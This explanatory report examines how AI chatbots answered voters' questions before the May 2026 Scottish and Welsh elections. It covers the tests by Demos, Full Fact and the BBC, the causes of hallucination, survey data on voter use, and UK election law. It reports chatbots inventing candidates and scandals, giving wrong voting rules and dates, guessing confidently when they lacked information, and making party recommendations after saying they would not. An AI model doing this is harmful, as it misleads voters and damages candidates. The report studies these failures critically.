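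Full Fact used the companies' APIs, and both companies that replied objected to this. OpenAI said that this was not the typical consumer experience of ChatGPT, and added that some prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second point is serious, because a model that cannot open a link has no access to the picture. This probably explains one of the stranger results, in which ChatGPT described an AI-generated image of a rally in Wigan as a car boot sale, and Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as the back of a bus. Both descriptions look like guesses. But when a model has no access to a picture, its answer should make that clear, and it is quite ordinary for users to paste in links.

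Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel that did not represent how most people use AI. Full Fact had used Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The first two belonged to an older generation, but Full Fact described Gemini 3 as Google's most recent. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in seven of the 33 entries for errors before publication, compared with eleven for 2.5 Flash and ten for 2.5 Pro. The newer model did somewhat better, but the models' age does not explain all the errors.

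Google also retested the claims on the Gemini website after Full Fact contacted it, and said that "they were consistently debunked". By then many of the fact-checks were presumably online. Full Fact had already found that all the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected their answers once its article was out, and that in other cases Grok and a Gemini model cited its articles in their new answers. A retest at that stage shows that Gemini could find a correction, but not what it would have told someone who asked before the correction existed. Publication also did not always help. Two Gemini models still called a fake photograph of the Earth real, and Grok corrected one false statement about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he was not the mayor.

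X did not reply to Full Fact's request for comment about Grok.

Meta and Google had made the same complaint about developer access in 2024. It has much less force against Demos, which tested the services as the public uses them, so OpenAI had to base its objection on the version and on web search instead. Both disputes arise because outsiders don't know which model a given user will get. Full Fact said that it sampled several Gemini models for this reason. The companies do know, and could answer such criticism by publishing error rates for their free products on the same questions.

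### Asking every day for ten weeks

Full Fact has since tried a design that avoids the main weakness of a one-day test. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a planned series, fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, then annotated the responses to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

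Besides factual accuracy, Full Fact assessed whether a chatbot cited good sources, admitted uncertainty, gave current information, gave materially the same answer over time and to differently worded questions, and treated civic subjects in a balanced way. These criteria separate failures that the Demos categories put together. For example, a chatbot that states last year's rule fails on timeliness, while one that gives the right rule on some days and the wrong one on others fails on consistency. The Demos test would have counted both as errors, though it might have missed the second if the chatbot happened to be right on 27 March.

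Full Fact found that the models answered many of its questions accurately, and that none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented old information as current, and one failed to give a coherent answer. Several gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations. That mistake is a particular risk for Scottish voters who ask about ID, and Demos had recorded the same wrong advice in March.

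## The errors and their likely causes

Demos singled out several false answers, including the wrong advice about ID. Some were about how and when to vote, and others about the candidates.

### False answers about voting

*Almost one in three voters saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave a date for the election that was wrong by more than two months. The potential harm depends on whether the date was too early or too late. A date more than two months too early would have fallen before 7 March, so a voter who read it on 27 March would have thought the election was over or, more likely, noticed that something was wrong. A date in July or later is more dangerous because it looks plausible. Registration closed on 20 April, 17 days before the real polling day, but a voter who believed the election was in July would have expected to have until at least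 20 June to register.

Few people who were already registered would have kept believing the wrong date until May, because officials send every registered voter a poll card showing the election date. Unregistered voters don't get a card, and they were also the people who could miss the registration deadline.

The false claim that voters needed photo ID could have led some people without it to decide that they couldn't vote. The Electoral Commission (2026) stated in its booklet for voters that they did not need photo ID or a poll card, and Midlothian View's *Midlothian voters reminded of registration deadlines ahead of May’s election* (2026) adds that photo ID isn't needed at Scottish council elections either. People would have had little reason to doubt the false answer, since Scottish voters did have to show photo ID at the 2024 general election.

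### False answers about candidates

Replika named a candidate who did not exist. A voter who planned to support this person would not have found the name on the ballot paper and would have had to choose again in the polling booth. That is a nuisance, but the voter would have discovered the mistake before voting.

Other responses placed real candidates in the wrong contest. This mistake is easy to make in Scotland, where each voter has a lilac ballot paper for the constituency and a peach one for the region, and one person may stand in both contests. If a chatbot says a candidate is standing in a constituency when she is only on her party's regional list, her supporters will not find her on the lilac paper. Her name won't help them much on the peach one either, because voters mark a party or an independent on that paper. A voter who doesn't know this could easily use the wrong vote to support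 her.

The made-up scandals could do more harm, because nothing in the polling booth would correct them. Replika invented an accusation of nepotism against a candidate, and another response contained an expenses scandal that never happened. A voter who believed either story might have switched to a rival without the candidate ever knowing why. Candidates cannot answer such a claim as they would a false leaflet, because it appears only on one voter's screen. It is also hard to say who would be legally liable for it.

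Gemini misstated a candidate's position on the Scottish assisted dying bill. A voter who cared strongly about the issue could have voted for someone who held the opposite view as a result. The voter could not easily have caught the mistake by looking at the candidate's party, because MSPs had a free vote on the bill and parties were divided.

Another answer falsely claimed that a fraud investigation involving the SNP was still going on. According to Robinson, the answer said that people who had already been cleared were still under investigation. Unlike the made-up scandals, this investigation had really taken place, so a voter might remember reading about it and find the false claim more convincing.

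These examples are the ones that Demos and journalists chose to publicise, so they are probably worse than the typical error.

### The links

A good link lets a voter check an answer. Demos found that nearly half of the responses gave no official source or link, and that some of the links provided were broken. The chatbots could easily have given an official source for many of the practical questions, such as the Electoral Commission's website, where voters can find their polling station by postcode.

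Pages at least a year old made up 44% of ChatGPT's citations. A page from 2021 can still explain the two ballot papers correctly. But a page that was a year old on 27 March 2026 dated from before the new constituencies became law, so it could contain very little information about who was standing in them.

OpenAI objected that web search was available, but the citations suggest that ChatGPT searched the web for at least some of its answers and still made errors. This is not certain, because a language model can also write web addresses from memory, and these often don't work. That may explain some of the broken links, though websites also move and delete pages.

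Grok had by far the lowest error rate of the four chatbots, but its links were often poor. A voter who follows a bad link from a correct answer cannot use it to check the answer, and may even reject the answer. Users therefore benefited from Grok's accuracy only if they took its answers on trust, a habit that is riskier with ChatGPT because it made more errors.

Chatbots had done better in at least one case two years earlier. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* reports that ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity both listed the right candidates for the Welsh constituency of Alyn and Deeside and linked to reliable sources.

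Robinson also describes an analysis by Peec AI, which tracks what AI services mention and cite. The analysis used 5,000 neutral prompts about British politics. Facebook was the most-cited source, ahead of the BBC, parliament and Wikipedia. Robinson objects that a Facebook page has no editorial standards. This is a fair worry for claims about other people, but a little-known candidate's Facebook page may be the best source for that candidate's own opinions.

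### Out-of-date information

Demos recorded the services' answers, which cannot establish why the services gave them. A researcher could investigate the causes by asking each question several times, with web search on and off, and reading the linked pages. An invented detail tends to change between attempts, like the three wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, while an error copied from an old page tends to stay the same. Without such checks, one can only compare the errors with the known ways in which chatbots go wrong, some of which fit much better than others.

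The claim about the SNP investigation seems to come from outdated information. A long investigation produces many articles that are correct when published, and its end produces comparatively few. A model whose knowledge cutoff came before the end would have no record of it. A model with a later cutoff might still have been trained on far more text containing "under investigation" than "cleared", and so be more likely to produce the first.

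Web search should solve this problem but can reproduce it. If the search returns an article from the middle of the investigation, and the model summarises it in the present tense without accounting for its date, the answer will be false even though the summary matches the article. The age of ChatGPT's citations shows that its searches did return old pages, although a different service may have made this particular error.

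ChatGPT's wrong election date is the hardest of the reported errors to explain. An old training cutoff is not a good explanation, because Scottish Parliament elections normally take place on the first Thursday in May every five years, and the 2026 date, 7 May, had been public for years. This also made the error one of the easiest to avoid. The date of the last general election, 4 July, doesn't explain the answer either, because it is slightly less than two months after 7 May. ChatGPT may have found a page about some other election, or it may just have produced a wrong date.

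Old pages could also explain some of the mistakes about candidates. According to the Electoral Management Board for Scotland's timetable, the list of candidates was not final until 1 April, so on the day of the test the only official lists online were from earlier elections, though a search could also find party announcements and local news. Many of those lists were for constituencies with the same or similar names but different boundaries.

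A model could put real candidates in the wrong contest even when it uses a current official page. Scottish Borders Council's *Candidates announced for upcoming Scottish Parliament election* (2026), for example, lists the seven candidates for Ettrick, Roxburgh and Berwickshire and then those for Midlothian South, Tweeddale and Lauderdale, and a model could mix up the two lists. The council published the page after the test, so it cannot have caused the errors Demos found, but pages of this kind are common.

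Some of the text that models learn from or find online was never true. In 2025 Amazon withdrew a series of fake biographies of senior Scottish politicians, apparently written by AI. According to Robinson, one of them described John Swinney, who is from Edinburgh, as a half-Polish teacher from Akron, Ohio. There is no sign that these books affected the answers Demos collected. If a chatbot did repeat their false claims, the errors would be harder to detect than ones it made up itself, because the answer could cite a source.

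### Too little text about local candidates

The invented candidate and the made-up scandals probably have a different cause, because the models had seen little or nothing about the people involved. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument published in *Nature*. Models rarely get a capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training text. A candidate for a Scottish constituency, like most people's birthdays, is likely to appear far less often.

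Their rule of thumb is that a model's error rate will be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. It is based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, Turing's method puts the chance that the next bird will be of a new species at about 20%. Similarly, if many facts appear once in the training text, there must be many similar facts that don't appear at all. A model that answers questions about those facts in the usual confident style will mostly be wrong.

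The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues gives the exact result. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them that answer a question found nowhere else in the training text. The smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question is m, and δ again measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the text.

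With a billion examples, the third term on the right is only about half a percentage point, so the rule of thumb is nearly exact. With 5,000 examples, the term is greater than 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. A model's training text may well contain no more than a few thousand separate facts about Scottish candidates. For a group that small, the theorem describes a mechanism but cannot predict an error rate. The theorem applies to a model straight after the first stage of training, before the company has tried to reduce its errors.

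The false stories fit this explanation, since expenses and nepotism are among the most familiar kinds of scandal in British politics. A model with information about typical political scandals but none about a particular candidate would produce such stories when asked what scandals surround them. The question also makes a false story more likely by assuming that scandals exist. Raters' preference for agreement, described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, can teach a model to accept this assumption. Companion chatbots such as Replika may be especially likely to accept it because they are designed to keep a conversation going.

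The stories may have been based on real scandals about other people who shared a candidate's name. AlgorithmWatch found in 2024 that models sometimes merged people with the same name.

Gemini's error about assisted dying could have come from either cause. If the candidate was a sitting MSP, their votes on the bill would be on record, and the error could have come from an old or badly summarised page. A new candidate might have mentioned the subject only once, at a local meeting or in reply to a questionnaire. Because parties were divided, a model could not reliably infer the candidate's position from their party, so it would have had to find that one statement or guess.

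### A British rule in a Scottish election

A chatbot could have given the wrong advice about ID without using an outdated page or making anything up. Photo ID is compulsory at local elections in England, which were also held on 7 May 2026. A search for whether voters needed ID that day would therefore have found many current, official pages that were accurate for England but wrong for Scotland. The same advice had been correct in the Alyn and Deeside test of 2024, when ChatGPT-4o added a reminder to bring photo ID.

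Kalai and colleagues say their theory does not cover errors of this kind, which depend on something the user has not stated. Their example is a question about phones that the model takes to mean mobile phones when the user meant landlines. "Do I need ID to vote?" is incomplete in the same way, since the answer depends on where the voter lives and which election they mean. A good chatbot would ask for these details or give the rule for each case.

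Giving the more common rule is excusable only if the question did not mention Scotland. Demos asked about three Scottish constituencies, so at least some of the questions probably made the context clear. If so, the model had the information it needed and still gave the wrong rule. The cause of this error is the easiest to guess, and a company could fix it with very little work because the correct rule is short and the same for every voter in Scotland.

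### Why the chatbots did not say "I don't know"

None of these gaps in a model's information would have misled anyone if its answers had disclosed them. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI when they wrote the 2025 paper, blame models' guessing on the tests that companies use to compare them, because those tests give no credit for "I don't know". Their *Nature* article gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined far more often and made many fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on the usual measure, the share of all questions answered correctly.

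The incentive to guess remains when a web search finds nothing useful. Human raters may strengthen it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to invent a plausible answer rather than admit that it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs L points, then a model that has a probability p of being right should answer only when

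p − (1 − p)L > 0, that is, when p > L/(1 + L).

With no penalty, guessing always pays. With a penalty of 3 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Demos's percentages work out to 178 entirely accurate responses, 109 with errors and 33 that were neither. Under this scoring, with a penalty of 1 point for each response with errors, the five services together score 69 out of a possible 320. With a penalty of 3 they score −149, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by answering nothing. The total is zero at a penalty of about 1.6. This scoring is harsh on partly accurate responses, which count as complete failures, but a voter who misses the chance to vote because of a wrong date might think a penalty of 3 too low.

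The proposal is limited as an explanation of the errors in Scotland. Public tests may reward guessing, but companies don't have to train their products to do well on them. OpenAI's own guidance, which the *Nature* article cites, already ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

An experiment in the same article shows why companies might hesitate. The researchers had four leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. Every model made fewer errors, but the method also reduced the number of correct answers, so a company that adopted it would have fallen in the usual rankings.

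For election questions, the loss would often be worth it. A chatbot that invents a candidate will probably invent a different one the second time, which the check would catch. The check would help much less with the ID rule or the SNP investigation, because the same misleading pages would probably produce the same wrong answer twice.

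## Who used chatbots, and what the BBC found in Wales

How much these errors mattered depends partly on how many voters asked chatbots about the election. Two surveys from the last week of the campaign give some idea, though their results seem at first to conflict.

### Two surveys before polling day

The polling company Opinium questioned 2,005 UK adults online for Demos between 30 April and 6 May, the day before the vote. Opinium weighted the results to match the UK population and added enough people in Scotland and Wales to have 1,000 in each, according to its *AI, elections and online misinformation*. Across the UK, 20% said they had used a chatbot or an AI search service to look for information about the May elections, which Demos equated to more than 10 million adults. Local Government Lawyer also reports that 47% were worried about chatbots giving inaccurate information about elections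 and candidates. Almost half (49%) did not trust chatbots for election information, the same share as for social media.

*From chatbots to the ballotbox*, by Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, describes a survey that the University of Strathclyde ran in Scotland with the pollster Survation in the week before the vote. In the survey, 71% of respondents said they had never used AI chatbots for election-related purposes, as did nearly 90% of those over 65. About one in ten had used a chatbot to research parties' policies, learn about candidates or leaders, or check political claims, and 7% had used one to help decide who to vote for. Only 13% considered AI-generated political information completely or very accurate, while 40% agreed that it was biased.

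Younger people used chatbots much more. A quarter of those aged 25 to 34 said they had used AI tools often or very often for information about the election, as did 16% of those aged 16 to 24. In the youngest group, 13% had used a chatbot to help choose a party or candidate, the headline finding of the University of Strathclyde's *More than one in 10 voters under 25 used AI*. The text of Luxton and colleagues' article doesn't give the sample size, which matters for groups this small. A survey of 1,000 people in Scotland would normally include about 120 aged 16 to 24, so 13% would be about 16 people, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

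Luxton and colleagues also say that scepticism is sharpest among the heaviest users, citing the 48% of the youngest age group and 47% of the next youngest who thought AI was biased. These figures compare age groups rather than users and non-users, so the young people who distrust chatbots could be the ones who avoid them.

### Why the figures differ

If 71% never used chatbots, up to 29% used one at least once, compared with 20% in Opinium's survey. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Opinium asked about finding information on the elections, whereas Strathclyde's "election-related purposes" could also include checking a politician's claim or asking for voting advice. A scale from "never" to "very often" also counts people who tried a chatbot once and might have answered no to a yes-or-no question. Unlike Opinium, Strathclyde included 16- and 17-year-olds.

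Opinium asked about AI search as well as chatbots, which should have raised its figure. The increase may have been small, because people who read an AI Overview may not think of that as using AI.

Opinium's figure on deepfakes also shows how sensitive such surveys are to wording. Lepper reports that 30% had seen a deepfake or AI-generated video, audio, clip or image about a candidate or politician, which would include an obvious joke. In England, the Electoral Commission found that only around one in ten had come across deepfake material, according to *Learning from the 2026 elections* (Lowther, 2026).

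The trust figures are also compatible. Strathclyde's 13% leaves out everyone who thinks AI information is fairly accurate, so it doesn't mean the other 87% distrust it.

### Has use grown since 2024?

Robinson compares Opinium's 20% with "around 13%" in 2024 and concludes that chatbot use is climbing fast. The 13% comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of 4 July 2024. They describe the 13% as eligible voters who had sought political information relevant to their vote in the week before the election.

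Their question was much broader and covered any use of a chatbot in the previous four weeks for information or advice on UK current affairs or political issues, including the election. Someone who asked a chatbot about hospital waiting lists in early June would count. The 13% equals 32% of chatbot users, a figure that CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting* wrongly presents as the share who sought advice on how to vote.

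In the same questionnaire, Luettgau and colleagues also gave people a list of sources and asked which they had used to find out about politics in those four weeks. Only 9% chose chatbots. This figure may be lower because people tick the sources they rely on and forget one they used once.

Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen, in *How AI is shaping elections*, repeated this question with 2,137 UK adults in 2026, and 20.3% chose chatbots. This is a better comparison than Robinson's, and it suggests that use more than doubled. But 93.1% of their sample had used a chatbot at least once, so it may have overrepresented keen users. This might also explain why they found no significant difference between age groups. Use has very probably grown since 2024, but it is hard to say by how much.

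| Survey | People | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, July 2024 | 2,499 UK adults | Asked a chatbot about UK politics or current affairs in the past four weeks | 13% |
| Same survey | Same | Chose chatbots from a list of political sources | 9% |
| Yousefi and colleagues, 2026 | 2,137 UK adults | Chose chatbots from a list of political sources | 20.3% |
| Same survey | Same | Had used AI to help decide how to vote | 4.5% |
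| Opinium, 30 April–6 May 2026 | 2,005 UK adults | Used a chatbot or AI search for information on the May elections | 20% |
| Luxton and colleagues, week before 7 May 2026 | People in Scotland | Used a chatbot for any election-related purpose | Up to 29% |
| Same survey | Same | Used a chatbot to help decide how to vote | 7% |

### What voters asked, and which chatbots they trusted

Records of real conversations do not rely on people's memories. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes how Jonathan Nagler of New York University analysed conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. Between 5% and 18% of queries were political, and people asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as who to vote for. The users were not specifically Scottish voters, but the finding weakens OpenAI's objection that Demos's questions did not reflect typical use.

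Voters may also have the most reason to ask chatbots the questions that chatbots answer badly. Lowther notes that large majorities in the Commission's English survey found it easy to get information about voter ID and voting methods, but fewer found it easy to learn about candidates. When voters can't find information about a local candidate, a chatbot is likely to have little text about that candidate for the same reason.

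Yousefi and colleagues found that people trusted ChatGPT the most of any AI model and Grok the least, with 32.8% calling Grok extremely untrustworthy. ChatGPT was also the most used, at 75.9%. In the Demos test, ChatGPT made about five times as many errors as Grok. People may have good reasons to distrust Grok that are unrelated to election dates, but public trust was a poor guide to how accurately a chatbot would answer questions about the Scottish election.

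### The BBC's fictional voters in Wales

Wales elected its parliament, the Senedd, on 7 May under a new system with 16 constituencies, each electing six members from party lists. Shortly before the vote, BBC Wales journalists posed as fictional voters and questioned six chatbots: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok. CARE, a Christian charity, reports that the journalists asked who to vote for, who the local candidates were and how the voting system worked.

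All the chatbots described the new voting system accurately but did much worse on local details. Some put a town in the wrong constituency. More than one listed candidates who were not standing in the constituency, and even the better lists left people out. Gemini named a Senedd member who had died in 2025. Claude wrongly indicated that Rhun ap Iorwerth was no longer leader of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party.

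The contrast fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucinations, because far more pages would have described the new system than would have described any one candidate. The new constituencies probably made things worse, because older pages would have linked Welsh towns to seats that no longer existed.

The BBC test also avoids one objection to the Demos test, which is that Demos asked about candidates before nominations had closed in Scotland. The Welsh lists were public by the time the BBC ran its test, and nobody who had died in 2025 could have been on them. A wrong name probably did less harm in Wales, though, because voters there chose a party or an independent candidate and could not pick an individual from a party's list.

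The journalists also asked the chatbots for voting advice. Some refused at first, but all eventually made a recommendation. According to Robinson, ChatGPT directed one floating voter towards Labour or Plaid Cymru, and Grok directed the same voter towards Reform UK.

Two well-informed friends might also disagree about a voter with mixed opinions, so this doesn't prove that either chatbot was wrong. But Reform is a long way from both Labour and Plaid Cymru, so either one chatbot misjudged the match or the voter had said too little to justify any recommendation. To find out which, the journalists would have needed to ask each chatbot many times and change the voter's opinions one by one. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 comparison of chatbots with established voting tools is much stronger evidence of bias.

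Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly*, notes that ChatGPT and Claude often say they cannot give voting advice and then suggest a party or candidate anyway. Erikson still wants the advice to remain available, because a chatbot can start from whatever the user already knows. The older online tools mostly attract educated people interested in politics. This is a good argument for making the advice better, but the people it would help most are the least likely to notice a bad recommendation.

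OpenAI told the BBC that ChatGPT gave accurate information but could make mistakes. Google said it had designed Gemini to present several points of view, and advised people to double-check its answers. CARE and Robinson report examples from the test but no error rate, so the examples can't show whether chatbots were more reliable in Wales than in Scotland.

### Do chatbots leave people misinformed?

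Besides their survey, Luettgau and colleagues ran an experiment to see what people believed after using a chatbot. They asked 1,147 UK residents to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of these topics, selected at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) or a search engine, and rated all the statements again. The researchers used the ratings for the other two topics to estimate how much people's answers would have changed without any research.

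Research made people more inclined to believe the true statements and less inclined to believe the false ones, by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. On the statistical model's scale, the effect of research was 0.26 and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search users.

This is good evidence that the chatbots were not much worse than search, but not that the two were equal. The 95% range for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, and the researchers had decided beforehand that anything between −0.05 and 0.05 was too small to matter. They treat the fact that their range encloses this narrower band as support for equality, but the usual rule is that the whole range should fit inside the band. Chatbots could therefore have been moderately worse or moderately better than search.

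Some of the statements were also doubtful. One of the "true" ones was that renewables already provided 50% of UK energy. They provided about half of the country's electricity, but a much smaller share of its energy. A participant who discovered this would have appeared to become less well informed. Such mistakes affect both groups, but make a real difference between them harder to detect.

The choice of topics limits the experiment more than either problem does. Immigration and climate change are among the most discussed subjects in British politics, so a model has plenty of text about them to learn from. Many of the errors that Demos publicised were about little-known candidates, or about a rule that differs between Scotland and England. The experiment doesn't show whether someone asking about those things would learn more from a chatbot or from search. Its chatbots were also older and mostly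 lacked web search, so current ones should be better.

The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes from this work that fears about chatbots and elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". That seems right for well-known national issues. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found a similar result in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but about as much as people who used Google.

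Users' own opinions are weaker evidence, because someone who believed a false answer would also have called it accurate. In the 2024 survey, 87% of those who gave a view on the chatbots' political answers thought they were accurate.

A chatbot that works from official information may do better than these general ones. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, which had access to California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums. They randomly assigned voters to BallotBot or an ordinary digital guide. BallotBot's users were better at answering detailed questions about the proposals and less overconfident about what they knew.

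### Persuasion

Chatbots can also change people's opinions, especially when instructed to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Extra training in persuasion made models more persuasive by up to 51%, and changing their instructions did so by up to 27%. Both had more effect than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. These methods worked by getting the models to use more information, but when the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, they found that the methods also made the information less accurate.

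A chatbot may now be better at persuasion than almost any person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than even the elite debaters.

Researchers have also seen effects before real elections. heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising* describes experiments in several countries, including Britain, in which some preferences moved by about ten percentage points. Erikson mentions Canadians and Americans who changed their planned votes after talking to chatbots that researchers had told to support a particular party.

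The experiment by Luettgau and colleagues seems to contradict these results. In a second part, with 1,711 people, they told GPT-4o either to flatter the user or to argue for one side, and neither version changed people's beliefs more than the ordinary one did. But they told the persuasive version to use only true information, and the participants had a research task to complete. A chatbot with fewer restrictions could easily have a larger effect on someone who was only discussing the issue.

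Most of the persuasion results therefore show what a campaign or an AI company could do with a chatbot if it wanted to, rather than what happened when someone in Scotland asked an ordinary one about a candidate. Yousefi and colleagues come closer to everyday use. Among people who had asked AI about a politician, 10.1% said the answers made them less favourable towards that politician and 9.6% said more favourable. People are not very good at judging what has influenced them, but the two groups are almost the same size.

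### The Scottish result

There is no evidence that chatbots changed the result of the Scottish election. Luxton and colleagues suggest that chatbots may have had a significant effect on how some groups voted, but their survey measured how many people used one to help them decide, and people who ask for advice may ignore it or already agree with it. The Electoral Commission said after the count that it had not seen significant deepfakes affecting the election, but this does not cover private conversations with chatbots.

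A rough calculation gives a plausible size for the effect. Suppose 7% of voters used a chatbot to help them decide, as in the Strathclyde survey, and a quarter of them received an answer with an error, close to the combined rate for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in the Demos test. If one in ten of those people changed their vote because of the error, that would be fewer than two voters in a thousand, or about 50 in a constituency where 30,000 people voted. The one in ten is a guess, and probably a high one, since many errors would have nothing to do with the choice of party.

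Fifty changed votes could decide a very close seat, but only if most of them helped the same party. Invented scandals about candidates from different parties would partly cancel out. A chatbot that consistently recommended one party would be more dangerous, even if it never got a fact wrong. Late influence was certainly possible. Ipsos' *A third of voters in Holyrood election only made their minds up in the last week* draws on a poll that included 2,809 people who had voted.

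Public confidence can suffer even if the election result is unaffected. *Fake News, Real Concern* (Carman, 2026) reports a February survey in which the Scottish Election Study asked roughly 735 people how much AI-generated fake news and three other threats would influence the May election. Those who expected more influence were less satisfied with Scottish democracy, even after Carman allowed for age, party and views on independence. Carman notes that the dissatisfaction may have come first.

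Wrong advice about how to vote could have stopped people from voting, but the election results would not show this. Someone who stayed at home because a chatbot wrongly said they needed photo ID, or who missed the registration deadline because it gave the wrong election date, would look like any other non-voter. To count such people, researchers would have to ask non-voters what they had believed about the rules and where they had read it.

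## The Electoral Commission's call and the argument over the law

In March 2026, British law gave voters and candidates almost no recourse if a chatbot's false answer harmed them. After Demos published its results, the Electoral Commission, led by Vijay Rangarajan, called for new legal duties on AI companies. The Commission itself has no power over what chatbots tell people.

### What Demos proposed

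Demos made more detailed proposals. It wanted AI companies to be liable under defamation and electoral law for what their chatbots produce, to have safeguards for accuracy, and to give researchers access to data. Liability would mostly help candidates whom a chatbot had falsely accused of something. Voters, who could miss their chance to vote if a chatbot gave them the wrong polling day, would depend on the accuracy safeguards. Access for researchers could settle disputes such as the one over which version of ChatGPT Demos had tested, though it would not correct any answers.

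On 19 May, the day before the report came out, Azzurra Moores of Demos gave evidence to the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee (*Modernising Elections*, 2026). The MP Lewis Cocking complained that none of the witnesses had suggested anything radical enough. Moores replied that AI companies should not be allowed to let chatbots spread misinformation during regulated election periods. In those periods, she said, chatbots should have to be accurate and keep within limits on bias, and companies should have to publish more about what happens on their services.

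Regulated periods are the months before a vote when spending limits apply. For parties at a Scottish Parliament election they last four months, so the rule would have covered 27 March but not a false story that a chatbot generated about the same politician a year earlier. Moores accepted that British politics is now close to a permanent campaign.

She also said that Britain needed a general law on AI but that passing one would take too long, so she preferred to amend existing laws within a year or two.

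### What the Online Safety Act covers

In the Demos test, a chatbot made up a story that a real candidate had to repay £4,000 in wrongly claimed expenses. Whether the Online Safety Act applies to such a case depends first on whether the service searches several websites or lets users share its answers with each other.

If the story appeared in AI Overviews, it would be part of Google Search, which the Act covers. ChatGPT can search several websites, so it should be covered too, though it is less clear whether the search duties extend to answers it writes without searching. The case for Replika being outside the Act is stronger, because its users mostly talk to it in private and do not use it to search. For Grok, it may matter whether the voter asked in the separate app or on X, since Ofcom chose to investigate X but not xAI. Clyde & Co's legal summary *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes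 that Ofcom thought the Online Safety Act probably already covered AI-generated content, but that doubts remained about how robust the rules were.

Even a company clearly covered by the Act has duties only about certain kinds of content. In written evidence to Parliament in April 2026, Full Fact explained that the Act deals with misinformation only when it also amounts to an offence, such as stirring up racial hatred, or when it falls within the rules on content harmful to children. Wrongly telling an adult that the election is in July does not fall into either category.

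The Act's strongest duties require services to take steps to prevent people from encountering content that amounts to a "priority offence". The main priority offence relevant to elections is foreign interference, which is hard to prove and requires a link to a foreign power. Nobody has suggested such a link for the false stories in the Demos test.

In September 2025 a minister pointed out that the Act also covers some election offences, including making false statements about candidates. Full Fact noted in reply that these offences are not on the priority list and that Ofcom's guidance on recognising illegal content leaves them out. A company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met its duties, so it has little legal reason to look for such statements. Full Fact wants Parliament to add the main election offences to the priority list.

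That change would help with the invented expenses story only if the chatbot's answer amounted to the offence.

### The offence of false statements about a candidate

Section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to make or publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result of an election. A person who reasonably believed the statement was true has a defence. The rules for Scottish Parliament elections contain a matching offence.

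The expenses story easily meets part of this definition. It is a false statement of fact, and an accusation of fiddling expenses is about personal conduct, not political opinions. The AI company also arguably published the story, since it runs the service that showed it to the voter.

The purpose of affecting the result is much harder to establish. A court would not recognise a chatbot as having purposes, and the company's purpose was to run a service that answers questions about everything. The company probably did not know that the answer existed. Unless someone there had set the chatbot up to damage the candidate, a prosecutor would have very little evidence of that purpose. If the candidate complained and the company did nothing, that would show carelessness, but not an intention to affect the result.

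The law works better against people who repeat the story. A rival campaigner who copied it into a leaflet would have the purpose the law requires, and their only defence would be that they had reasonable grounds for believing it. Relying on a chatbot's answer might not count as reasonable grounds, because most chatbots warn users that they make mistakes.

Even deliberate fakes can fall outside the criminal law. In October 2025 a fake video showed George Freeman, a Conservative MP, defecting to Reform UK. He reported it to the Metropolitan Police, who said it did not meet the legal test for a crime (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). Freeman was not a candidate in an election at the time, which alone would have ruled out the 1983 offence. Mortimer also mentions the law on malicious communications, under which there seem to have been no prosecutions for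 political deepfakes.

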